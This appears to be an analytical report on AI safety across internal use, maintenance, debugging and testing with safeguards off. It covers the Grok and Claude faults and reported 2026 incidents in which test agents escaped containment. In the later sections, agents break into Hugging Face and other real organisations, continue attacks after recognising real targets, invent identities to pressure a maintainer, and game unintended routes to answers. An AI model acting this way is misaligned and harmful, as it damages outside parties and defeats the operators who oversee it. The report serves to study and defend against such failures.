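Periodic assessments aren't tied to public releases, but they can miss a model's period of internal use. Suppose an assessor examines a company for four weeks in every 26, and a new model begins six weeks of internal use at a random time. The two periods overlap with probability (6 + 4) ÷ 26, or about 38%, so most such models would reach the public without having been in internal use during an assessment. METR published its report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and tentatively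 plans the next assessment for late 2026. Periodic assessment is well suited to judging a company's monitoring and habits, which change more slowly than its models, but it can't replace a check before staff first use a new model.

### What developers report about their safeguards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked developers about internal deployment for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI answered that outside experts had completed their safety tests after broad internal deployment, when many teams already had the model for normal use. Another developer answered that its external tests came first, so developers can choose the order. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

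The institute also listed possible safeguards, including keeping logs of internal use for at least 30 days, analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and restricting helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need and receive access for a limited time. OpenAI described a monitoring system instead of choosing from the list. The system covers its standard internal coding agents and reads their full conversations, including their reasoning and tool calls. Another developer reported formal requirements for internal use that are less strict than those for public release.

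OpenAI has changed its position since an earlier round of the survey, when it told the Future of Life Institute that models would need additional safeguards during development if they had reached, or were likely to reach, "Critical" capability, the top level in its safety framework. In the 2026 round, it wrote that internal deployment already deserves attention when a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity, because such a model might be able to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. These are the company's own descriptions, and a survey can't establish how well the safeguards work. METR found that monitoring varied in quality, which is a reason to want outside tests of the safeguards.

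### Legal duties

According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the voluntary EU Code of Practice all address internal use and set out two main duties. Frontier model developers must make and carry out a plan for managing the risks of internal use. They must also produce reports on these risks that describe their safeguards and the risks that remain.

A duty to plan and report does not require a developer to obtain outside tests before its staff use a model. A developer could schedule external tests after broad internal deployment, as OpenAI did, and explain in its report how it manages the risk until then. How much protection the rules provide therefore depends on the quality of the plans and on whether regulators challenge weak ones.

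Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report format that would satisfy all three sets of rules. They recommend a new report whenever a company internally deploys a model that is substantially more capable or riskier, with an argument for why that deployment is safe. They would let companies focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model and give some details, such as indicators of threats from the company's own staff, to regulators in confidence. A company that writes the argument before giving staff access can still reconsider the deployment, whereas an argument written later, like an evaluation at public release, comes after internal use has begun.

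### Whether staff need the same safeguards

There is a reasonable case for lighter rules inside a company. Employees have training, the company knows who they are, and it can log everything they do. Some of them need a model that doesn't refuse, for example to find out what a criminal could do with it. Requiring a full release evaluation before any employee could use a model would also delay the monitored use through which Anthropic and OpenAI discovered problems their tests had missed.

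These arguments mostly concern people who might misuse the model. They are much weaker for harm from the model's own actions, because even a well-trained engineer can give it an ordinary task and not know what it will do three hours later. The model may also have more access inside the company than any customer could give it. Logging helps explain an incident but can stop one only if somebody reads the log in time. A company can therefore relax some safeguards for its staff while keeping or strengthening others.

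| Lathe's safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Sensible rule for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifier | A user gets help with something harmful | Off for named staff with a research need, for a limited time |
| Approval of commands | Lathe does something that nobody wanted | At least as strict as for customers |
| Sandbox | Lathe reaches systems outside its task | Stricter, because the company's own code is within reach |
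| Monitoring | Harm continues unnoticed | Live, with the power to pause a session |

Lathe's maker could also limit early use. If 20 engineers tried the new version for a week with read-only access to files, they would run 1,000 sessions. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 2,000 sessions would then have about a 39% chance of appearing, and it could not damage any files. The restriction would also hide some failures, such as deleting the wrong file, so the company would have to add permissions in stages and watch closely after each step.

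## Maintenance and debugging modes

Staged access helps the engineers at Lathe's maker find faults, but they then have to open up the system to repair them. Factories face the same problem with industrial robots. The robots normally work behind a fence, but people go inside to teach them new movements, repair them or clear jams, often with some of their protections off.

### People inside the fence

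*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classifies 369 accidents in which robots injured workers in Korea from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The remaining 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but during what the paper calls abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. These shares don't measure the accident rate per hour in each mode.

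OSHA's technical manual on robots cites studies in Sweden and Japan that found a similar pattern, with many accidents happening during programming, testing, repair or adjustment. In one accident it describes, a worker cleaned a dirty sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker. In another, someone accidentally switched on the power while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. OSHA's *Robotics* lists a 1984 case in which a worker entered a robot's range to do maintenance and was pinned against a steel safety pole.

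OSHA recommends that a robot move no faster than 250 mm (10 inches) per second while a worker teaches it in manual mode. At that speed, an arm takes two seconds to cover half a metre, which gives the worker some time to step away. With a hold-to-run control, the robot moves only while the worker holds down a button.

For work that doesn't need power, the worker switches off the energy supply, locks the switch and attaches a tag so that a colleague can't turn the machine back on by mistake. This procedure is called lockout/tagout.

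OSHA warns that some safeguards used in automatic mode may not be active in manual mode. The fence no longer separates the worker from the robot, so the low speed and the hold-to-run control have to protect the worker instead.

### The same work on AI systems

Maintaining an AI system includes updating its weights or system prompt, restarting it, and changing its serving software, which sends requests to the right computers and turns the model's numerical output into text.

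Maintenance and debugging can be dangerous while they are going on, and they can also leave a danger behind. For Lathe, the hazards might look like this:

| Work | Hazard during the work | Hazard left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the weights | One job alternates between the old and new versions | The new version ignores an instruction that the old one followed |
| Editing the system prompt | Customers receive an unfinished draft | An old instruction contradicts a new one |
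| Changing the serving software | Requests fail or reach the wrong server | A rare fault alters some answers for weeks |
| Restarting | Lathe stops halfway through moving a database | A setting returns to an unsafe default |
| Debugging | Lathe acts with the engineer's permissions | The extra access stays open |

The two hazards need different defences. Limiting what Lathe can reach during a repair protects customers until the repair is finished, but it doesn't prevent faults that appear afterwards. To find those, the company has to check the repaired system in the state customers will use. xAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of changes that left faults behind.

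### Retired instructions in Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a model called Grok and runs a bot of the same name that answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 the bot posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI's statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, traces this to an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update added a set of retired instructions to what the model received.

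xAI noticed the bad answers the next morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 pm, roughly 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the same starting time and duration from xAI's posts.

xAI experimented with the instructions and identified the lines responsible (passage also quoted in Willison, 2025). One line described the bot as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others instructed it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

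None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A tester who tried them on a question about football might have seen nothing wrong, because the harm depended on what other users had already written.

xAI describes two stages of testing before it releases a new version. It evaluates the model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the whole system, including the bot's system prompt and tools. Tests of the model alone could not have caught this fault, because xAI changed the text the model received and left the weights as they were. In the notation used earlier, *c* changed and *w* did not. xAI adds that its other services using Grok models were unaffected.

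Tests of the whole system could have caught the fault, and xAI doesn't explain why they didn't. Perhaps nobody ran them because nobody treated a change to upstream code as a change to the bot, or perhaps they used a version of the system without the retired instructions. xAI's repairs fit either explanation. It deleted the instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered the bad answers, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

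Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have contributed, though xAI blames only the retired lines. Outsiders can't separate the effects because a published prompt doesn't show what other code adds to it before it reaches the model.

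xAI had already had trouble with its prompts. In May 2025 it blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, and promised that nobody would be able to change the prompts without review. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), the signatories asked which checks xAI had introduced since then, and whether it had followed a different process for the updates in May and July. A rule that someone must review every edit to the prompt might not have caught the July change, since the edit was to the code that assembles it.

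Retired code has caused expensive failures in other industries. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had not installed the new code on one of eight servers, where a reused switch then activated an obsolete function. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident as an example of severe harm from a single change under ordinary oversight.

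### Serving faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. As with Grok, nobody had changed the weights, but here the text the model received was also correct. The faults were in the software and servers that ran the model.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
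| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Stray characters | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions | 2 September |
| Word selection | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word could drop out of consideration | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic gives two dates for the start of the word-selection fault. On 12 September, it reported no ongoing issues in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), but it was still installing the routing repair on its own platform, which it finished by 16 September.

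The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong kind of server, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Someone who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it for the rest of the conversation.

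Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. It writes that its evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

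A calculation shows how easily a benchmark can miss a fault this rare. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong server, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. For a fall of *d* to be twice the standard error (the typical chance variation in a score), with a normal score of *p*, the benchmark needs about

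4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

questions. For *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.0016, that is 250,000 questions. At the worst hour's share of 16%, the fall would be 3.2 points and 625 questions would be enough. Sticky routing makes the test harder still. If the router kept the whole benchmark run on one kind of server, the run would have a 99.2% chance of containing no misrouted questions at all.

This assumes that the benchmark's requests are routed the same way as customers' requests. A test on a separate set of servers would not detect the fault, no matter how many questions it included. Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

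A repair exposed the word-selection fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. They didn't know that the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model settings and numbers of requests processed together.

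Anthropic describes these faults as a loss of quality and does not report whether they changed the model's refusals. The faults still matter for safety evaluation because the serving software also has to select the words of a refusal correctly.

### Sessions that skip permission checks

The word-selection fault could also change depending on whether Anthropic's debugging tools were on. Switching on extra tools to examine a fault slightly changes the configuration, and the fault may then not appear. With coding agents, debugging can differ much more from ordinary use, because people sometimes switch off the checks that limit what the agent does.

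Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex normally ask the user before running certain commands, and both have a mode that turns these prompts off. A programmer might use this mode for debugging, such as when an agent has to repeat a failing test fifty times, but people also use it for ordinary jobs that they don't want to supervise.

In its 2025 guidance for Claude Code, Anthropic advised people who turn off permission prompts to run the agent in a container (a disposable, isolated environment) without internet access. It warned that an agent running arbitrary commands could lose data, damage the system, or leak information after reading malicious instructions hidden in a file. In OpenAI's 2025 documentation for Codex, approvals and the sandbox are separate settings. A user can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox, or turn off both, which OpenAI advised only in an environment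 the user has already isolated by other means.

Skipping the questions removes the chance for a person to notice a bad command before the agent runs it. It doesn't change the model's training or any checks that the company runs on its own servers.

Published evaluations cover part of this mode. Benchmarks for coding agents may contain hundreds of tasks, so they usually run without anyone approving each command. They also usually run inside disposable containers, much as the companies advise people to use this mode. They give much less evidence about the same agent on a programmer's own laptop, where it may find saved passwords, other people's files and an open internet connection. The companies recommend containers as a precaution, but that advice doesn't show how often the agent does harm without one.

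A fair argument for skipping approval requests is that people stop reading them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list alert fatigue and time pressure among the weaknesses of human oversight, and they expect some companies to relax permission checks for speed.

Suppose Lathe proposes a harmful command in 10 of 10,000 sessions. An attentive user stops 9 of these commands, while a tired user who approves nearly everything stops 2. Skipping approval then lets through 9 more harmful commands than the attentive user would, but only 2 more than the tired user would. A container without internet access limits the damage from all 10 however attentive the user is, so it may protect a tired user better than approvals do.

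Some protections for robot maintenance could be adapted to debugging sessions. A version of the hold-to-run control would end the session unless the engineer confirmed every ten minutes that she was still there. That would stop Lathe from running unsupervised after she had left, which was one of the mistakes in the procedure study discussed earlier. The equivalent of isolating the energy supply would be withdrawing Lathe's passwords and network access before the session begins. Reducing speed helps less, because Lathe can delete a database with a single command, and slowing that command down helps only if somebody reads it before it runs.

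### Recording what the tests covered

Configuration management means recording exactly what is running, controlling who can change it, and deciding what to test after each change. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues make it part of their case against Google DeepMind's published safety argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, relying mainly on tests of whether the model could act covertly and understand its own situation.

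The reviewers object that developers keep updating models between major releases. They argue that evidence about one version is no guarantee for an updated version unless the developer controls the changes and repeats earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. They cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company had already validated the underlying product.

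The argument is sound, although a result can still be some evidence about the next version even if it guarantees nothing. The Grok case strengthens the argument. A short list of instructions drastically changed the bot's behaviour, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also found that DeepMind's paper didn't make clear whether its claim covered only the model or also its harness, memory, tools and safeguards. Without knowing what the claim covers, nobody can tell which changes affect it. The reviewers had only limited contact with DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the argument to decide on a release or had published it as exploratory research. Their criticism is strongest if DeepMind relied on the argument for a release decision.

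They recommend that developers record the model and monitor versions, prompts, harness and tools used in each evaluation. The Claude faults are a reason to also record the serving software and hardware type.

OSHA suggests monitoring the checksums of a robot's safety settings, which is a quick way to compare such records. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does. Lathe's maker could monitor checksums of its prompts too, but it would have to compute them from the complete text that reaches the model. A checksum of the stored prompt would have missed instructions that other code added later, as happened with Grok.

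Even a perfect match would not have revealed the word-selection fault in Claude, because the fault arose while the software was running. To find such a fault, the company has to send fixed requests through the live system and compare the answers, or preferably the probabilities behind them, with those from a trusted version.

### Which changes need new tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve developers' policies. Nine of them, all but Cohere's, NVIDIA's and xAI's, address when or how often to evaluate a model. Evaluation typically takes place during training, before deployment and after deployment.

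The events that require a new evaluation mostly concern dangerous abilities. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR reviewed, which Anthropic has since replaced, required a full assessment when a model became notably more capable (equivalent to four times the effective computing power) or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if they meant that its earlier reports no longer applied.

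According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes a safety margin by setting alert thresholds below the dangerous levels of ability. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either. The reviewers want developers to state which observations would invalidate that assumption, since DeepMind says in its safety argument that its models lack certain abilities, some of which it is actively improving.

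The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reassess the system's conformity after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

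These rules would treat the same change differently. Suppose a fault like Grok's causes a retired instruction to make a service that ranks job applicants mark down anyone with a career gap. The model is no more capable than before, so the change wouldn't trigger the tests in the developers' frameworks. Under the Act, the unplanned change could well be a substantial modification, because it may affect the system's accuracy. Conversely, an update that made a general chatbot much better at hacking could trigger a developer's framework without being a substantial modification, since the chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

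Both approaches have a practical weakness. A provider may not know whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the changed system, and a developer may not know that a model has become more capable until it has measured it. Neither rule can decide by itself which changes to test. Lathe's maker would need an inexpensive check after every change and a more thorough one after some:

| Change to Lathe | Tests before customers use it |
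|---|---|
| New weights | Full evaluation in every mode that uses them |
| New system prompt | Behaviour tests in the main chat product and the fallback model, which both use the prompt |
| New serving software | Fixed requests through the live route, compared with the previous version |
| New tool or network access | Tests of permissions and containment in each mode that gains it |
| Restart with no intended change | Checksums and a few fixed requests |

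The company also has to choose which earlier version to compare the results with. Suppose it repeats the full evaluation whenever a safety score falls by more than one point from the previous version. If each of twelve monthly updates lowers the score by half a point, the score falls six points in a year without triggering a full evaluation. If the company instead compares each version with the last one it fully evaluated, the third update triggers a full evaluation.

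## Testing and training with safeguards switched off

When Lathe's maker fully evaluates new weights, it will want some runs with safeguards switched off. Suppose the blocking classifier stops 95 of 100 hacking tasks before they reach the model. A test with the classifier on would show at most five successes, whether the model could solve 10 of the tasks or 90. The company needs to know how many the model can solve to decide how strong the classifier has to be and to know what an attacker could do if the classifier failed. Refusals also hide ability, so some testers also use helpful-only versions of a model.

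With the classifier off, safety depends on containment, so the test is an operating mode with its own hazards. Comparing evaluation with deployment, Lu writes that testers may relax controls inside the boundary they are testing but should keep protective controls outside it. In deployment, people should block unsafe activity, but in a test they may let an expected failure continue to see what follows, and should stop the run if it threatens containment or reaches an agreed limit. The containment also has to hold against abilities that nobody has measured yet, since the purpose of the test is to measure them.

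Switching off the other safeguards places a heavy demand on the sandbox. Suppose Lathe tries something outside its task in 1 of 1,000 ordinary sessions, the classifier and approval prompts together miss 1 in 10 of these attempts, and the sandbox fails to contain 1 in 100 of the attempts they miss. If the layers fail independently, harm gets out in 1 of 1,000,000 sessions. In a hacking test with the classifier and approvals off, Lathe might make such an attempt in 1 of 20 runs, and harm would get out in 1 of 2,000. The sandbox would have to fail only once in 50,000 attempts, instead of once in 100, to bring the test back to the ordinary rate.

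### A test car without its emergency brake

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking worked when a person was driving but were off whenever Uber's system was in control.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, examined what was meant to replace the switched-off safeguards. According to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's own system could brake, but it was designed not to use emergency braking to reduce the impact of a crash that had become unavoidable. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to do that.

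The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing causes.

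People who supervise a machine that rarely needs help are known to become distracted in this way, so Uber had replaced an automatic protection with human attention, which tends to weaken over a shift. NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of safety by switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them. Uber later made those functions available while its own system was driving, which suggests that it could have tested the system without switching them off.

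### OpenAI's July test

OpenAI's July 2026 test, ExploitGym, relied on a network boundary instead of a person. It measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability. The models also ran without the system prompt that customers' versions receive, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions.

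Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a protected configuration. The other did most of the damage. It was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

OpenAI ran the agents in isolated containers without a direct internet connection. The agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI assumed that they could not get past this service. OpenAI had several warnings that this assumption was wrong.

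| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was exchanging messages through the shared service, and there was forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the service this way in June |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | The service had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
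| 7 July | – | Cyber tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs |

On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown vulnerability in the same service. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks and went looking for them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's live site. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

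The advice of 27 June is easy to criticise in hindsight, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But such signals are hard to interpret in test mode. An agent scanning a network would cause alarm in a customer's session, but in a hacking test it may look like expected behaviour. The responders also had no automatic rule to stop the run. When OpenAI resumed the tests, the leaders responsible for incident response had fixed the weaknesses they could see, but they did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were, and so did not understand what the agents were doing.

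Some of the behaviour came from training. The May warnings arose in training runs where agents were given tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. In other training tasks, agents found unintended routes to an answer and were rewarded anyway, which makes a model more likely to take such routes again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one run that contributed to the research model. A gap in containment during training can therefore do lasting damage even if nothing harmful gets out, because the learned behaviour remains in the weights in every later mode.

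Unsolvable tasks also contributed to the incident. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's internal evaluations, yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. By the formula used earlier for chemical plant accidents, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Difficulty may not explain all of this, since agents also spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the exchange.

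OpenAI concludes that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. The classifiers would almost certainly have done so, because they flag hacking tasks and the test consisted of hacking tasks, so they would have stopped a well-behaved agent too. The result for auto-review is more informative. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. A reviewer that stops only actions outside the assigned task could stay on during a test without hiding the ability being tested. OpenAI also reports that such behaviour was much rarer with its production harness and instructions, as the next section discusses.

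### Anthropic's review

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April.

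All six runs used exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were actually connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models had their safety training but ran without classifiers or production monitoring.

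| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
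| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic sees these incidents more as failures of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. That is fair for the early part of each run, when the model attacked what it had been told was a simulation. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued its attack after recognising that the systems belonged to a real company. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The newest model behaved best, but this is weak evidence that newer models are safer, because there was only one incident per model and the three exercises were different.

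Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, a rate that gives little information about how well Anthropic had sealed its test environments. Suppose 1% of a company's test runs take place on machines with an open connection, and agents look for such a connection in 1 of every 200 runs. Incidents would occur in only 1 of every 20,000 runs. The company could go months without noticing the problem, though testing the connection directly would reveal it on the first day.

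### A British test with the internet open

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models in July 2026. AISI allowed internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Both choices were common practice in the field.

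In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agents had been active since 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, although it writes that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

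Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, which makes these percentages a less reliable comparison of the models. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have helped to cause others.

AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within its scope. These two factors don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since some exceeded the scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

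### An unknown vulnerability and an open connection

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Classifiers, production system prompt, auto-review | Classifiers and production monitoring | Developers' cyber classifiers |
| Internet access as planned | No direct access | None | Open |
| How agents got out | Unknown vulnerability in a shared service | Connection left open by mistake | Through the permitted connection |
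| Outside harm found | Code on 41 Hugging Face workers, copied data and code | Break-ins at three organisations | None |
| How it came to light | Internal alert, after the victim had disclosed the attack | Review of past runs | Security alert while the test was running |

In every case, the safeguards that would normally block a harmful action were off, and nothing in their place could stop an agent as it acted. Many of the agents had also failed at their assigned task or seemed bound to fail. Checking that each task can be solved is therefore a safety measure that takes little effort, as well as good test design.

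The different ways out of the test environments call for different defences. Irregular and Anthropic could have discovered the open connection by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run. The same check would not have revealed a problem at OpenAI, because the direct route was closed and nobody knew about the weakness in the indirect one. A company can protect itself against unknown vulnerabilities only by assuming that some layer will fail and placing another behind it, with monitoring that doesn't depend on either. AISI allowed the connection deliberately, and that decision was the weak point. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

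Anthropic's prompts falsely told Claude that everything was simulated, which itself gave Claude less reason to hold back when it encountered a real company. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had named the systems that were in scope. Such an instruction takes only one sentence, but it relies on the model obeying, and OpenAI's agents worked around limits they had repeatedly encountered.

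### What developers have changed

OpenAI is cutting back outbound connections from its research computers. High-risk model code now has to run in a virtual machine with two separate layers of network isolation. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that is harder to escape than an ordinary container. The company already monitors models' written reasoning during internal coding, and is extending this monitoring to training and evaluation runs.

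A new rule for alerts is the change most relevant to the decision of 27 June. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Under the new rule, OpenAI expects the teams who are paged to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several groups of its servers. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team even earlier, more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but its engineers built this monitoring knowing what the agents had done, so the claim has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay test of its internal safeguards.

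Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and to examine the security of the outside companies that build its test environments. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and is extending the finer network controls from its other evaluations to its cyber challenges. Internet access now needs a specific justification. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these security changes and the work that remains.

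### Guidance for test environments

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The document uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order directed federal agencies to change the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

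The main audience is developers who test unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", in CISA's words, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes. The guidance therefore treats test mode as a hazard in its own right. A summary by lawyers in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out what it recommends:

- Before a run, assess the risks, limit the agent's access to what the task needs, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. Start only when senior leaders accept the remaining risk.
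- During a run, monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, and keep the agent away from the monitors and their logs.
- If an agent leaves its bounds, shut it down automatically, pause similar agents and keep the evidence.
- Before restarting, check that every control works and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

Under these practices, the 27 June alert would have led to a shutdown, and the 7 July restart would have had to wait for proof that containment held. For incidents during training, the agencies add that recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. Otherwise, a developer could teach a model to avoid its monitors by penalising it for what they caught.

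The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The definition probably covers Anthropic's case, since the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. It excludes actions that an outsider caused by planting instructions for the agent, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. A developer still has to prepare for such attacks, because an agent with its safeguards off may be easier to hijack.

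In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the NIST document is written for organisations that train or evaluate agents, when none of the outside organisations affected by agents' unauthorised actions was doing either at the time. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of such actions in training or evaluation between July and October, and by the executive's count there were probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The document's practices include notifying the people a developer has harmed. But the document is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige developers to secure their sandboxes, and a company such as Hugging Face can't inspect them.

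Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, which Lu cites. According to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, the directorate's annual threat report lists model testing and the unintended actions of AI agents among the new threats of recent weeks.

In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would go beyond guidance and legislate mandatory protections that companies must follow if they offer the most advanced models in Australia. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have to maintain security controls through all stages of development and deployment, and report incidents rapidly. Development includes testing, so such a law could make securing test environments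 a legal duty. There is no draft bill yet, and the announcement doesn't settle which models or companies the law would cover.

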